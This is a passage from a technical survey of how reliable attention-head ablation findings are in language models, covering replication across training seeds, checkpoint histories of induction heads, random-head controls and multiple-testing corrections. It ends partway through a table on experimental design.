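Models with the same architecture and name sometimes don't even behave the same way. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of their indirect object sentences correctly. Xu reports 13% for "GPT-2 124M", which has the same architecture and number of parameters, and concludes that a model of this size can't do the task.

The two figures almost certainly come from models with different weights. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used OpenAI's published model. Xu doesn't say where the 124M model in the pattern study came from, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which introduces the study's method, lists a 124M model trained on the FineWeb web dataset with nanoGPT, an open-source training program. Different weights would also explain why Xu's model gave the right name the higher score in only 57% of sentences, when Wang and colleagues found 99.3% for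 OpenAI's model.

If so, size isn't the obstacle, since OpenAI's model does the task with the same number of parameters. The difference could come from the data, the amount of training or the seed, and comparing these two models can't separate those causes. Prompts and scoring also differed between the studies, though hardly enough to explain the drop from 99.3% to 57%. Searching for name movers in the nanoGPT model would mean looking for the mechanism behind a task it barely does. A paper should therefore say which weights it used, because "GPT-2 124M" identifies only the architecture.

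### How often would the result recur?

Suppose that a finding, such as "the model has a head that copies names", holds in every one of $n$ independent training runs. The calculation is the same as for prompts that all give the same result, except that each training run now counts as one observation. If $p$ is the fraction of all possible runs in which the finding holds, its 95% lower bound is given by

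$$p^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column of the table gives the bound when one run is an exception.

| Training runs | Lower bound if it holds in all | Lower bound if it holds in all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A finding seen in one run might appear in only one run out of 20. To claim that a finding holds in at least 90% of runs, a researcher needs 29 runs without an exception. Bali and colleagues could do 50 runs because their smaller models had at most eight layers. Few people could do the same for a model with billions of parameters.

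The bound depends on what counts as the same finding. All six of Xu's runs learned to retrieve the code, so at least 61% of such runs should learn it. In five of the six, the selected heads were in the last three layers, which lowers the bound for that finding to 42%. The claim that heads 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15 do the retrieval was confirmed in one run and is doubtful in the second.

Researchers have to fix the criterion before looking at the runs. If they can choose afterwards between "the same layer", "a nearby layer" and "somewhere in the second half", they can nearly always find something that held in every run. The runs also have to be independent, so 50 checkpoints from one run count as one run. The bound applies only to the training procedure that produced the runs, including its data and optimiser.

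A count of successes ignores effect size. In Bektursun's experiment the count is a perfect five out of five, while the ratio varied almost threefold. It is better to report the effect in every run next to the count. (An interval for the average effect has to allow for the choice of prompts as well as the choice of seeds.)

### When one training run is enough

Many questions are about one particular set of weights. If a company wants to know whether a head affects the answers of its deployed model, that model is the whole population, and money is better spent on more varied prompts than on more training runs. The same is true of a historian's question about GPT-2 small, or of a monitor that reads one head's output in one product.

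Such a result no longer applies once the company trains a new model from scratch. The new model may have no counterpart in the same layer to the head the monitor uses, and the head at the old index will be unrelated.

Further training of the same weights is less disruptive, at least in the one case Xu examined. After 17,600 steps on FineWeb, the nanoGPT model had five heads that passed Xu's threshold for induction heads. After another 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, exactly the same five heads passed. Both datasets are ordinary English web text and the second phase was short, so fine-tuning on code or another language could have a larger effect. The comparison also used only attention patterns, so a company that relies on a head's ablation effect would have to repeat the ablation after each update, which takes far less compute than another training run.

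## What can one training run tell about when a mechanism forms?

Researchers can run the same ablation on checkpoints saved during training to see when a head begins to matter and whether it continues to. Most such histories cover a single run. Some mechanisms form at similar times in other runs of the same recipe, but which heads implement them at each stage is much less certain.

### The induction bump

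An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and so records at B's position that B came after A.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a narrow window early in training, where the loss curve has a visible bump. The models also acquired most of their ability to use context in this window. Olsson and colleagues measured that ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

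Induction heads form at about the same time as models get better at using context, but the timing could be a coincidence. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests this with a change to the architecture that shifted when induction heads could form, and the improvement in using context shifted with them. The paper also reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and small models used context much less well without their induction heads. It describes the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large ones.

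That caution was wise, because much else happens in the same window. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) puts the bump at about 2.5 billion tokens and notes that earlier work on Pythia found name movers and copy-suppression heads appearing between 2 and 10 billion tokens in models of every size. Benchmark accuracy starts to rise at about the same time. A head and a behaviour that both appear in this window may therefore be unrelated.

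### Ablating at every checkpoint

In a checkpoint study, a researcher ablates head $h$ at each checkpoint $t$, using the same probes each time, and plots the ablation effect $\Delta(h,t)$ against training steps or tokens. A head keeps its index within a run, so the curve follows one set of weights as they change. If the ablation replaces the head's output with an average, that average has to come from the same checkpoint, because the head's typical output changes during training.

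The spacing of the checkpoints limits what the curve can show. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The public checkpoints are at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step. No checkpoints are available between steps 512 and 1,000, when some of the most interesting changes occur.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the induction heads of Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint in that comparison is at 1.1 billion, so the heads could have formed at any point in between. A separate test in the same paper includes a checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where at least one head already attends to the right token 125 times as strongly as to other positions, above Xu's threshold of 50 times for an induction head. The first induction head had therefore formed by 2.1 billion tokens, roughly where Olsson's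 bump would put it. The first comparison gave a later date because it had no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6 billion tokens.

### Why the curve can mislead

Training tends to push logits further apart, so equal ablation effects at different points in training don't mean equal importance. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 1.0 to 0.5 early in training and from 5.0 to 4.5 at the end. Both effects are 0.5, and both times the odds of the right token over the wrong one fall by a factor of 1.65. But the head accounts for half of the early preference and only a tenth of the late one. An effect can also grow without the head becoming more important. If a model only became more confident, so that all its logits doubled, every ablation effect would double, but each head would still account for the same share of the logit difference. A plot of $\Delta(h,t)$ should therefore also show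 the intact model's logit difference.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) provides an extreme case, measured in loss. A small transformer must turn a string of characters and a short selector code into a target. In one version, each string has 20 possible targets, and the selector determines which one is right. The model soon learns to spread its probability evenly over the 20 targets, which gives a loss of $\ln 20\approx3.0$, and the loss stays there for a long time. Eventually the model learns to use the selector, and the loss drops almost to zero. Sahasrabudhe zeroed each of the model's 16 heads before, during and after this drop.

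| Stage | Rise in loss without head 0.3 | Rise without the next most important head |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| During | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| After | 3.69 | 3.61 |

After the drop, removing head 0.3 leaves a loss of about 3.7, which is higher than the 3.0 the model had before it could use the selector. So the ablation does more than undo what the model had just learned. The growth from 1.72 to 3.69 doesn't mean that the head became twice as important, because wrong choices add more to the loss once a model is confident.

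The tiny effects before the drop are also hard to interpret because ablation can't remove the model's use of the selector while the model ignores it. But the mechanism was already developing. Swapping selectors between examples began to raise the loss well before the overall loss fell, on average about halfway through the wait. So an early ablation effect of zero doesn't show when a mechanism began to form. In induction, a head that attends to the previous token contributes nothing to copying until a later head can use what it writes, so ablating it could have no effect on a copying task even after its attention pattern is complete.

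Using many checkpoints can also make a result look better supported than it is. *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studies how Pythia-14M handles ambiguous words, fits a regression to ablation effects from more than 150 checkpoints and obtains an effect of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.001. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so this standard error is very weak evidence of how much the effect would vary between training runs.

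Correlations between curves are just as easy to overrate. In the same study, the attention of certain heads accounts for up to 77% of the variation in the model's performance during training. But any two quantities that stay flat until about step 1,000 and then rise will correlate strongly, whether or not one depends on the other.

### Heads that matter only for part of training

Researchers often pick heads from the finished model and then check earlier checkpoints to see when they appeared. This misses any head that mattered only earlier in training. Xu instead searched for induction heads afresh at each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using one training run of each model and testing heads on random tokens containing a repeated pattern. (The paper describes ten checkpoints per model, but its list has nine, nine and eight.) Xu then compared the heads that passed at the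 last checkpoint with those that passed at the first checkpoint where any head did.

The Jaccard index between the early and final sets was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The sets are so small that very different changes can produce the same index. The published figures imply that in Pythia five heads passed early and three at the end, with two in common, which gives $2/(5+3-2)=0.33$. One more head in common would have raised the index to 0.6. In OLMo, one head passed early and remained in the set, and two more joined it later, which also gives 0.33.

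Some of the changes are too large to be explained by heads scoring near the threshold. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE attended to the correct token 165 and 156 times as much as to other positions, but by the end of training these figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

A head can lose its attention pattern and still affect the model's predictions. Xu zeroed groups of heads at the beginning and end of this history and measured how often the model's top prediction was the repeated token. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

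| Heads removed | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, heads that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Pythia's three dropouts had become attention sinks, and the model no longer depended on them for this task. In OLMoE, the two strongest dropouts had begun to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing just one of them, head 6.1, still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Xu regards finding that earlier occurrence as a step in induction. If so, these heads moved to a different part of the circuit instead of leaving it. Head 3.15 supports this reading. It attended to earlier occurrences throughout training and never passed the induction test, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points.

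The columns of the table aren't directly comparable, though. At the end, the intact models were right on only about 4–5% of these sequences, so a loss of 4.0 points is nearly all their accuracy. At the first checkpoint, accuracy must have been at least 10%, since removing heads lowered it by that much. Relative to what the model could still do, OLMoE's dropouts may have become more important rather than less. The logit difference would have avoided the floor at zero accuracy, but changes in scale would still have made the checkpoints hard to compare.

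*Start Making Sense(s)* describes two heads that matter at different stages of training. The researchers used pairs of phrases that share an ambiguous word, such as "marinated lamb", where the lamb is food, and "friendly lamb", where it is an animal. They measured the distance between Pythia-14M's vectors for the word in each pair. In the finished model, these distances explained 15% of the variation in human ratings of relatedness.

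Two heads in the third layer, numbered 3.1 and 3.2, attended strongly to the adjective. At each checkpoint, the researchers disabled these heads by zeroing the weights that determine where a head attends. Each head still wrote an output, but its attention no longer depended on the content of the words. Disabling 3.1 did damage earlier in training than disabling 3.2, a pattern the researchers call "passing the baton".

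The later head probably doesn't do quite the same job as the earlier one. When the researchers inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 3.1 still attended to the adjective, but 3.2 attended mainly to the word just before "lamb". In the original phrases the adjective always comes just before the noun, so both patterns select the same word. The researchers had no human ratings for the altered phrases, so they couldn't test whether ablating 3.2 would matter there.

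Attention to the adjective rose at similar steps in the nine other runs of Pythia-14M, but the researchers ablated heads only in the main run, so the other runs can't show whether this handover recurs.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked a two-layer transformer through training and found that heads changed roles there too. Heads that ended up as previous-token or induction heads were at first involved in predicting common short sequences of tokens. Calling such a head an induction head at step 8,500 would describe its later role.

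### What the model needed in order to learn

Ablating parts of a checkpoint shows what that checkpoint depends on, but it doesn't show what the model needed to reach it during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) therefore treat evidence from checkpoints as only correlational about learning, and they intervened during training instead.

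The model was a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of two labelled images followed by a new copy of one of them. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. In the finished model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together.

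Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same initial weights for each of the eight second-layer heads, with only that head switched on from the start. Every head learned the task, though later than the full model had. So no particular head was necessary for learning, and the additional heads mostly made it faster. The heads that learned fastest on their own weren't always those that emerged first in the full model, which suggests that one head's development affects another's.

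A finished model can also rely heavily on a component that wasn't needed for the ability to develop. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) removed part of the attention computation of one previous-token head in Pythia-410M, the part that distinguishes positions before a word from positions after it. The loss on repeated text rose from 0.52 to 2.24. When Li suppressed the same part throughout the training of small two-layer models, they still learned to copy, but took about 1.4 times as many steps, and their heads located the previous token in another way. The two experiments used very different models, but they support Li's warning that severe damage from an ablation doesn't establish that the component was needed during development.

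### One run per condition

Suppose a model trained on new data forms induction heads 30% later than one trained on the old data. With one run of each, the delay could come from the data or the seed. Separating the two takes several runs of each kind, as in one of Li's comparisons of small models. Five unconstrained models all formed the copying circuit at step 600, while five whose query-key matrices were forced to be symmetric took 1,740 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 241.

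Every constrained run was slower than every unconstrained one. If the constraint made no difference, this would happen by chance in one case out of

$$\binom{10}{5}=252$$

If a training condition has no effect on when a mechanism forms, the chance that all three runs with it are slower than all three runs without it is one in 20. The chance rises to one in two with one run per condition, because one of the two runs has to be slower and either is equally likely to be.

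Seeds can change the timing a great deal. Sahasrabudhe repeated nine settings of the selector task with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of the waiting time ranged from 22% to 71% of its mean. In the largest version, the waiting time averaged 10,867 steps with a standard deviation of 3,349, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ by several thousand steps.

This affects the paper's conclusion, based on single runs, that a higher learning rate always prolongs the wait. In the three-seed data for 10,000 training examples, the average waits at learning rates of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 were 5,950, 9,867 and 8,533 steps. The standard deviations were between about 1,900 and 3,800, so these runs can't establish how the three rates rank. With 20,000 examples, the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at a rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003, a difference that seed variation is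 unlikely to explain.

Xu's comparison of attention sinks has the same weakness. In OLMo, the share of heads that are sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, it climbed gradually, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 76% at the end. Both models trained on the same kind of data, and Xu attributes the smoother curve to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. The difference could equally be a peculiarity of either run, and Xu acknowledges that the findings describe these particular runs. The order of events is a little better supported. In both models, several induction heads had formed by about 20 billion tokens, and sinks made up half of all heads only after more than ten times as many tokens.

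### Does the timing recur?

The best evidence that it does is Trott's comparison of previous-token heads, or "1-back" heads, across Pythia seeds. At 16 checkpoints of each run, Trott recorded the highest average attention to the previous token that any head reached on a set of English stories. In all nine seeds of each model size, this maximum rose sharply around step 1,000, and the rise probably began between steps 512 and 2,000. Larger models began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

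Nine successes out of nine give a 95% lower bound of $0.05^{1/9}\approx0.72$, by the same calculation used above for repeated training runs. So at least 72% of runs of a given size should show this timing.

Li found the same timing in the original runs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In both models, the future previous-token head's attention to the preceding word rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. The timing was predictable, but before that window Li couldn't reliably tell from the measured properties of the heads' weights which head it would be.

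The agreement between seeds is less exact than it looks. Because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a head that formed at step 520 and one that formed at step 990 would seem to have formed together. Trott reports that the curves of two seeds of the same size have an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Most of the correlation therefore comes from all the curves having one rise in roughly the same place. The maximum could also come from different heads at different checkpoints, so the curve would stay smooth even if heads replaced one another as they did in Xu's models.

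All these runs also used the same training schedule. The learning rate rises gradually to its peak at about step 2,000, close to when the heads form. The schedule may therefore help determine when they form, and running more seeds with the same schedule can't show whether it does.

The seeds come from the PolyPythias release. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new models for it, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size including the originals. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches, so these runs can't show which of the two causes a difference.

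Training was mostly regular. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into phases by fitting a statistical model to summary measures of its weights. In Pythia-160M, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every seed. In Pythia-410M, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even after excluding two runs that went wrong.

In those two runs the loss spiked and accuracy ended lower than in the other eight. Their weights began to deviate well before their accuracy did. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so it's hard to say how often someone who trains a single model of this size would be studying an unusual one.

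Van der Wal and colleagues also point out that if every seed enters a phase at the same step, researchers can't use differences between seeds to tell whether that phase is connected to a circuit's formation. Olsson's architectural change was useful because it shifted when induction heads formed.

### Which claims have replicated?

| Claim | Training runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads appear at around step 1,000 in small Pythia models | Nine at each of four sizes | Replicates |
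| Attention to the adjective rises between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in Pythia-14M | Nine, besides the original | Replicates |
| Pythia-410M changes phase at a fixed step | Ten | Doesn't replicate |
| The selector task has a fixed waiting time | Three per setting | Doesn't replicate |
| Some early induction heads later drop out | One each of three models, seen in two | Unknown for other seeds |
| Ablating 3.1 hurts early and ablating 3.2 hurts late in Pythia-14M | One | Unknown |

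The claims that replicate are about attention and performance, not ablation effects. Trott didn't ablate any heads, and the other language-model studies ablated heads in only one run of each model. A head's effect on the logit difference could begin at different times in different seeds even if its attention pattern always appears at step 1,000, because the effect also depends on when later layers start to use the head's output.

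It is also unclear how far the regular timing extends beyond simple attention patterns in small models. Attending to the previous token is one of the first useful things a language model can learn, and the model learns it within the first 2% of training in every run. The later and more variable phases of Pythia-410M are a reason not to assume that the timing is as regular for abilities that develop after tens of billions of tokens.

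## Which controls and statistics turn an ablation score into evidence?

Most published ablation effects come from a single training run, and even within one run a score means little until a researcher compares it with something. Suppose removing a head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), which cuts the probability by about a third. A bug could produce that figure, and so could picking the largest of 144 noisy scores or removing any head from a layer the whole model depends on. Huang checked for each of these in GPT-2 small, and several of the checks changed the conclusion.

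The main task was copying, in which each prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts of this one form and 200 simple addition problems for comparison, then zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

### Testing the hook

A hook is code that intercepts and changes an activation while the model runs. The program that Huang audited had its hook after the output projection, which mixes the heads together. Moving the hook to the projection's input changed the scores almost completely. The correlation between the wrong and corrected scores was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the two lists again had no head in common.

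The faulty scores look plausible because they differ from head to head. Repeating the experiment can't expose the error, since the code is deterministic and gives the same scores every time. Huang's program therefore tests the hook on a small model before each experiment. It checks that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

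Not every check would catch this mistake. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes heads cumulatively in several different orders and notes that all the curves must meet once no head is left. A misplaced hook would pass that test, because zeroing all 768 output channels also removes everything the heads write. A more informative check compares the change in the layer's output with the head's own term, $W_O^h r^h$. The two should agree up to rounding and sign.

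### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got none of the additions right and 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so accuracy could not have shown any damage to addition and could have shown only large damage to copying. Log-probability could rise or fall on both tasks. On copying it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44%.

The usual bootstrap interval also fails when a score is at the floor. Huang's interval for accuracy on addition runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling 200 wrong answers never produces a right one. By the same calculation as for prompts that all give one result, 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 1.5%. Likewise, if removing a head changes none of 200 answers, its removal might still change one answer in a hundred overall.

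### Selecting heads on one set and testing them on another

Researchers who score every head and report the largest effects will overestimate them. If none of 144 heads had any effect, and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the largest score would average about 0.13 nats and the top five about 0.11.

The remedy is to choose heads on some prompts and measure their effects on others. Huang split the copying prompts into halves before computing any effects. Heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 had the largest effects on the first half. On the second half, ablating each of these heads separately had an average effect of 0.412 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This average does not measure the effect of removing all five together.

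The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Both halves use the same template with different words, so the correlation shows only that 100 prompts are enough to rank heads on this template. It doesn't show whether the ranking holds for longer lists or for copying a name from an ordinary sentence.

Researchers can test whether heads matter more widely by holding out a whole kind of prompt when selecting them. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of letters, in which the balance of Bs and Cs shifts the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then ablated those heads on an English task in which the model reads 16 reports, each supporting one of two states such as open or closed, and answers whether one state has more support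 than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the English task. Some of the heads' importance evidently carried over to very different prompts, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only because both tasks end in "yes" or "no".

Separate batches can still contain the same prompt. In three of the four letter orderings that Li and colleagues used, a given number of Bs allows only one possible prompt, so the evaluation batch repeats the prompt from the selection batch. They acknowledge this and give no prompt-sampling intervals in those cases. Their five "execution seeds" are five runs of the experiment on the same frozen weights, not five training runs.

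*ObserverBench* (2026) used separate prompts for fitting and confirmation. The researchers ranked all 784 heads of a model by attention, ablated the top 32 one at a time to choose eight, and tested those eight on 256 new prompts. They chose heads by the lower end of each head's bootstrap interval instead of its average, which makes it less likely that a head is chosen because of one or two extreme prompts.

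### Correcting for many tests

If a researcher tests 144 heads at the 5% level and none has any effect, about seven will still look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/144, the next below 0.05/143, and so on until one fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive below 5%. Huang didn't need either correction for the main result, because comparing one preselected group with controls on new prompts is one test, no matter how many heads were considered when selecting the group.

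Correction also requires enough random controls. If a researcher compares a score with $B$ random sets of heads, and $k$ of them score at least as high, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random sets, $p$ can't be lower than $1/21\approx0.048$. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of heads that read images, reports running into this limit. It tested 12 settings, so Holm's method required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042, which no effect could have reached, however large. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random sets, and the paper reran two settings with 250. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way would take 2,879 random sets.

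### Comparing with random heads

A matched-random control ablates as many heads as the selected set, chosen at random from the same layers. Huang first drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and ablating them had an average effect of 0.029 nats. Since four of the five selected heads lie in the first two layers, which feed all later layers, Huang also drew 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads. These averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets reached the selected heads' effect of 0.412 nats, so $p$ is about 0.001 for each control.

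These results rule out noise and the possibility that any heads from those layers would have done as much damage. But the test is easier to pass than a reader might infer from the p-value. When heads differ in their effects and the ranking repeats as closely as it did here, the top five from one half of the prompts will beat almost any random five on the other half, whether those heads copy words or are important for all text. The 1,000 layer-matched sets also come from only 31 heads, so they aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

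Li and colleagues used a more demanding control for the one letter ordering that gave them enough distinct prompts. In each of 99 trials, they repeated their whole search for heads on prompts whose condition labels carried no information. Each repeat had the same opportunity as the original search to find an effect by chance. The real result gave $p=0.01$, the lowest value that 99 trials allow. This kind of control is most valuable when the selection has many steps, because an elaborate search can often find an apparent effect in noise.

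Comparing an ablation with one random group of heads is not enough. In the study of pattern selectivity, Xu at first compared each group of heads with a single random group. Removing five heads selected for continuing sequences lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 38 percentage points, while removing the random group lowered it by 3.4, which made the selected heads look eleven times as damaging. Xu then tried ten random groups, which lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5 and a maximum of 73. At least one random group therefore did more damage than the selected heads, so $p$ can't be below $2/11\approx0.18$.

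Xu attributes the large losses from removing random heads to layer 0, where the model first processes its input. That fits OLMo 1B, whose five selected heads are all in layer 0, but Pythia's five are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. For Pythia, a likelier explanation is that some random groups included previous-token heads, which are part of the circuit, since removing those heads lowers performance on this task by 28 points.

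The next table compares five of Xu's results with their ten random groups, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column gives each result's distance from the random mean in standard deviations.

| Heads removed | Change | Random groups | Ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition, Pythia, indirect object | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Name movers, OLMoE, indirect object | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
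| S-inhibition, OLMo, indirect object | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Task-specific, OLMo, sequences | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Task-specific, Pythia, sequences | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Xu calls the OLMoE result the most specific of all because of its ratio of 34, but the ratio is that high mainly because the random average is close to zero. Relative to the spread of the random groups, the evidence is if anything slightly stronger for Pythia's S-inhibition heads. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, ablating Xu's single random group had raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the contrast as infinite. Across ten random groups, accuracy instead fell by an average of 6.6 points. Ratios are best avoided here in favor of a comparison with the spread or, better still, a plot of every random group.

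Researchers can match controls to the selected head on more than its layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* also matches heads by how much they attend to images. *ObserverBench* accounts for output size and attention, and uses controls that share their keys and values with the selected head, as groups of heads do in many recent models. Closer matching excludes more alternative explanations, such as that ablating any head with such a large output would do this much damage, but it leaves fewer heads to draw from. The ablation effect itself is the one thing researchers must not use to match or choose controls, because controls picked for their small effects would guarantee a difference.

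### Is the damage specific to the task?

As a last check, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the five selected heads and 0.011 for random heads, with $p=0.078$. So removing the selected heads also had an effect of about 0.27 nats on addition, two thirds of its effect on copying. Huang then committed to reporting the next result whatever it was, and ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task. The difference shrank to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.274.

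The random sets differ from one another mostly because heads differ, so more prompts won't remove that spread or reveal a real effect. A p-value of 0.274 means that about a quarter of random sets favoured copying over addition at least as much as the selected heads did. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference was 0.492 and $p$ was 0.001, so the same procedure can detect specific damage when it exists.

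The location of the heads in GPT-2 small supports the same conclusion. Three of the five are in layer 0, which is too early for induction heads, though they may well supply something that induction heads use.

But addition is a weak comparison task. The model can't do it, so there is no ability for an ablation to damage, and a loss of 0.3 nats on an answer with a probability of 0.06% is hard to equate with the same loss on one at 44%. A task that the model does about as well as copying would be better. Huang also judged specificity only against heads from the whole network. Heads from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison, since early heads tend to affect every task.

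### Tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. They ran the tests on two circuits that programmers had compiled into a transformer and four that researchers had discovered. Two of the discovered circuits perform the indirect object and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. The other two perform induction and complete Python documentation in smaller models.

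| Test | Question | Discovered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do circuit and full model outscore each other about equally often? | None passed |
| Independence | Is what remains without the circuit unrelated to the full model's performance? | Induction passed |
| Minimality | Does every connection matter more than a superfluous one? | Induction and documentation passed |
| Sufficiency | Does the circuit imitate the model better than random circuits do? | All four beat random circuits of up to 30% of the model, two of them up to 90% |
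| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one of equal size? | All four or three of four, depending on the random circuits |

The compiled circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues measured how much removing a superfluous connection matters. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. By this standard, about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit could be removed with little loss.

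Partial necessity is the circuit version of a matched-random control. Ablating the circuit has to do more damage than ablating at least 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level. With 100 random circuits, that means doing more damage than at least 96 of them. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. The test is harder to pass when the random circuits may include the selected parts, so a report should specify which kind it used.

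A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no difference, so it can easily pass with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

They also found that the damage from an ablation can be misleading on its own. When they replaced activations with those from a sentence with altered key words, removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit hurt performance more than removing the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The result of a comparison with random sets can therefore also depend on the replacement, so researchers should use the same one for the controls and the selected heads.

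### Resampling prompts and training runs together

None of these controls covers the choice of training run. Sellam and colleagues devised the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for it. The method resamples the training runs with replacement and, separately, the test examples, then computes the average effect. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the averages reflects chance in the choice of both runs and examples. An ablation compares the intact and altered versions of the same weights, so each repetition should use the same runs and prompts for both.

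Pairing scores by run helps when runs differ widely. Sellam and colleagues measured how closely gender associations in their 25 BERT models followed employment statistics for 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across runs, and from 0.0 to 0.4 after further training on sentences with swapped pronouns. Although the ranges overlap, the correlation fell within most runs, by 0.162 on average ($p=0.001$).

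Training from scratch on the altered sentences seemed to lower the correlation by another 0.064 compared with this extra training. Resampling only the training runs gave $p=0.005$, resampling only the occupations gave $p=0.053$, and resampling both gave $p=0.132$. A researcher who treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest would have resampled only the training runs and reported a clear improvement.

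The bootstrap can't make up for missing runs. With one training run, every resample contains only that run, so the bootstrap estimates zero variance between runs. With five, it underestimates that variance by a fifth on average. If prompts share templates, researchers should resample the templates, because 300 prompts from three templates can carry as little information as ten independent ones.

### How many seeds, templates and prompts?

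Suppose a researcher runs $P$ prompts from each of $T$ templates on models from $S$ training seeds, using the same prompts for every model. Each measurement is the overall mean plus a deviation for the seed, one for the template, one for that template in that seed (the interaction), one for the prompt, and a residual for that prompt in that seed. If these deviations are independent, the mean effect has variance

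$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{ST}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{TP}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{STP}$$

The residual isn't measurement noise but the particular way one model reacts to one prompt.

This example uses invented standard deviations of 0.4 nats for seeds, 0.3 for templates, 0.3 for the interaction, 0.5 for prompts and 0.5 for the residual. Each design below has 1,000 measurements.

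| Seeds × templates × prompts | Standard error for models trained this way | Standard error for this one model |
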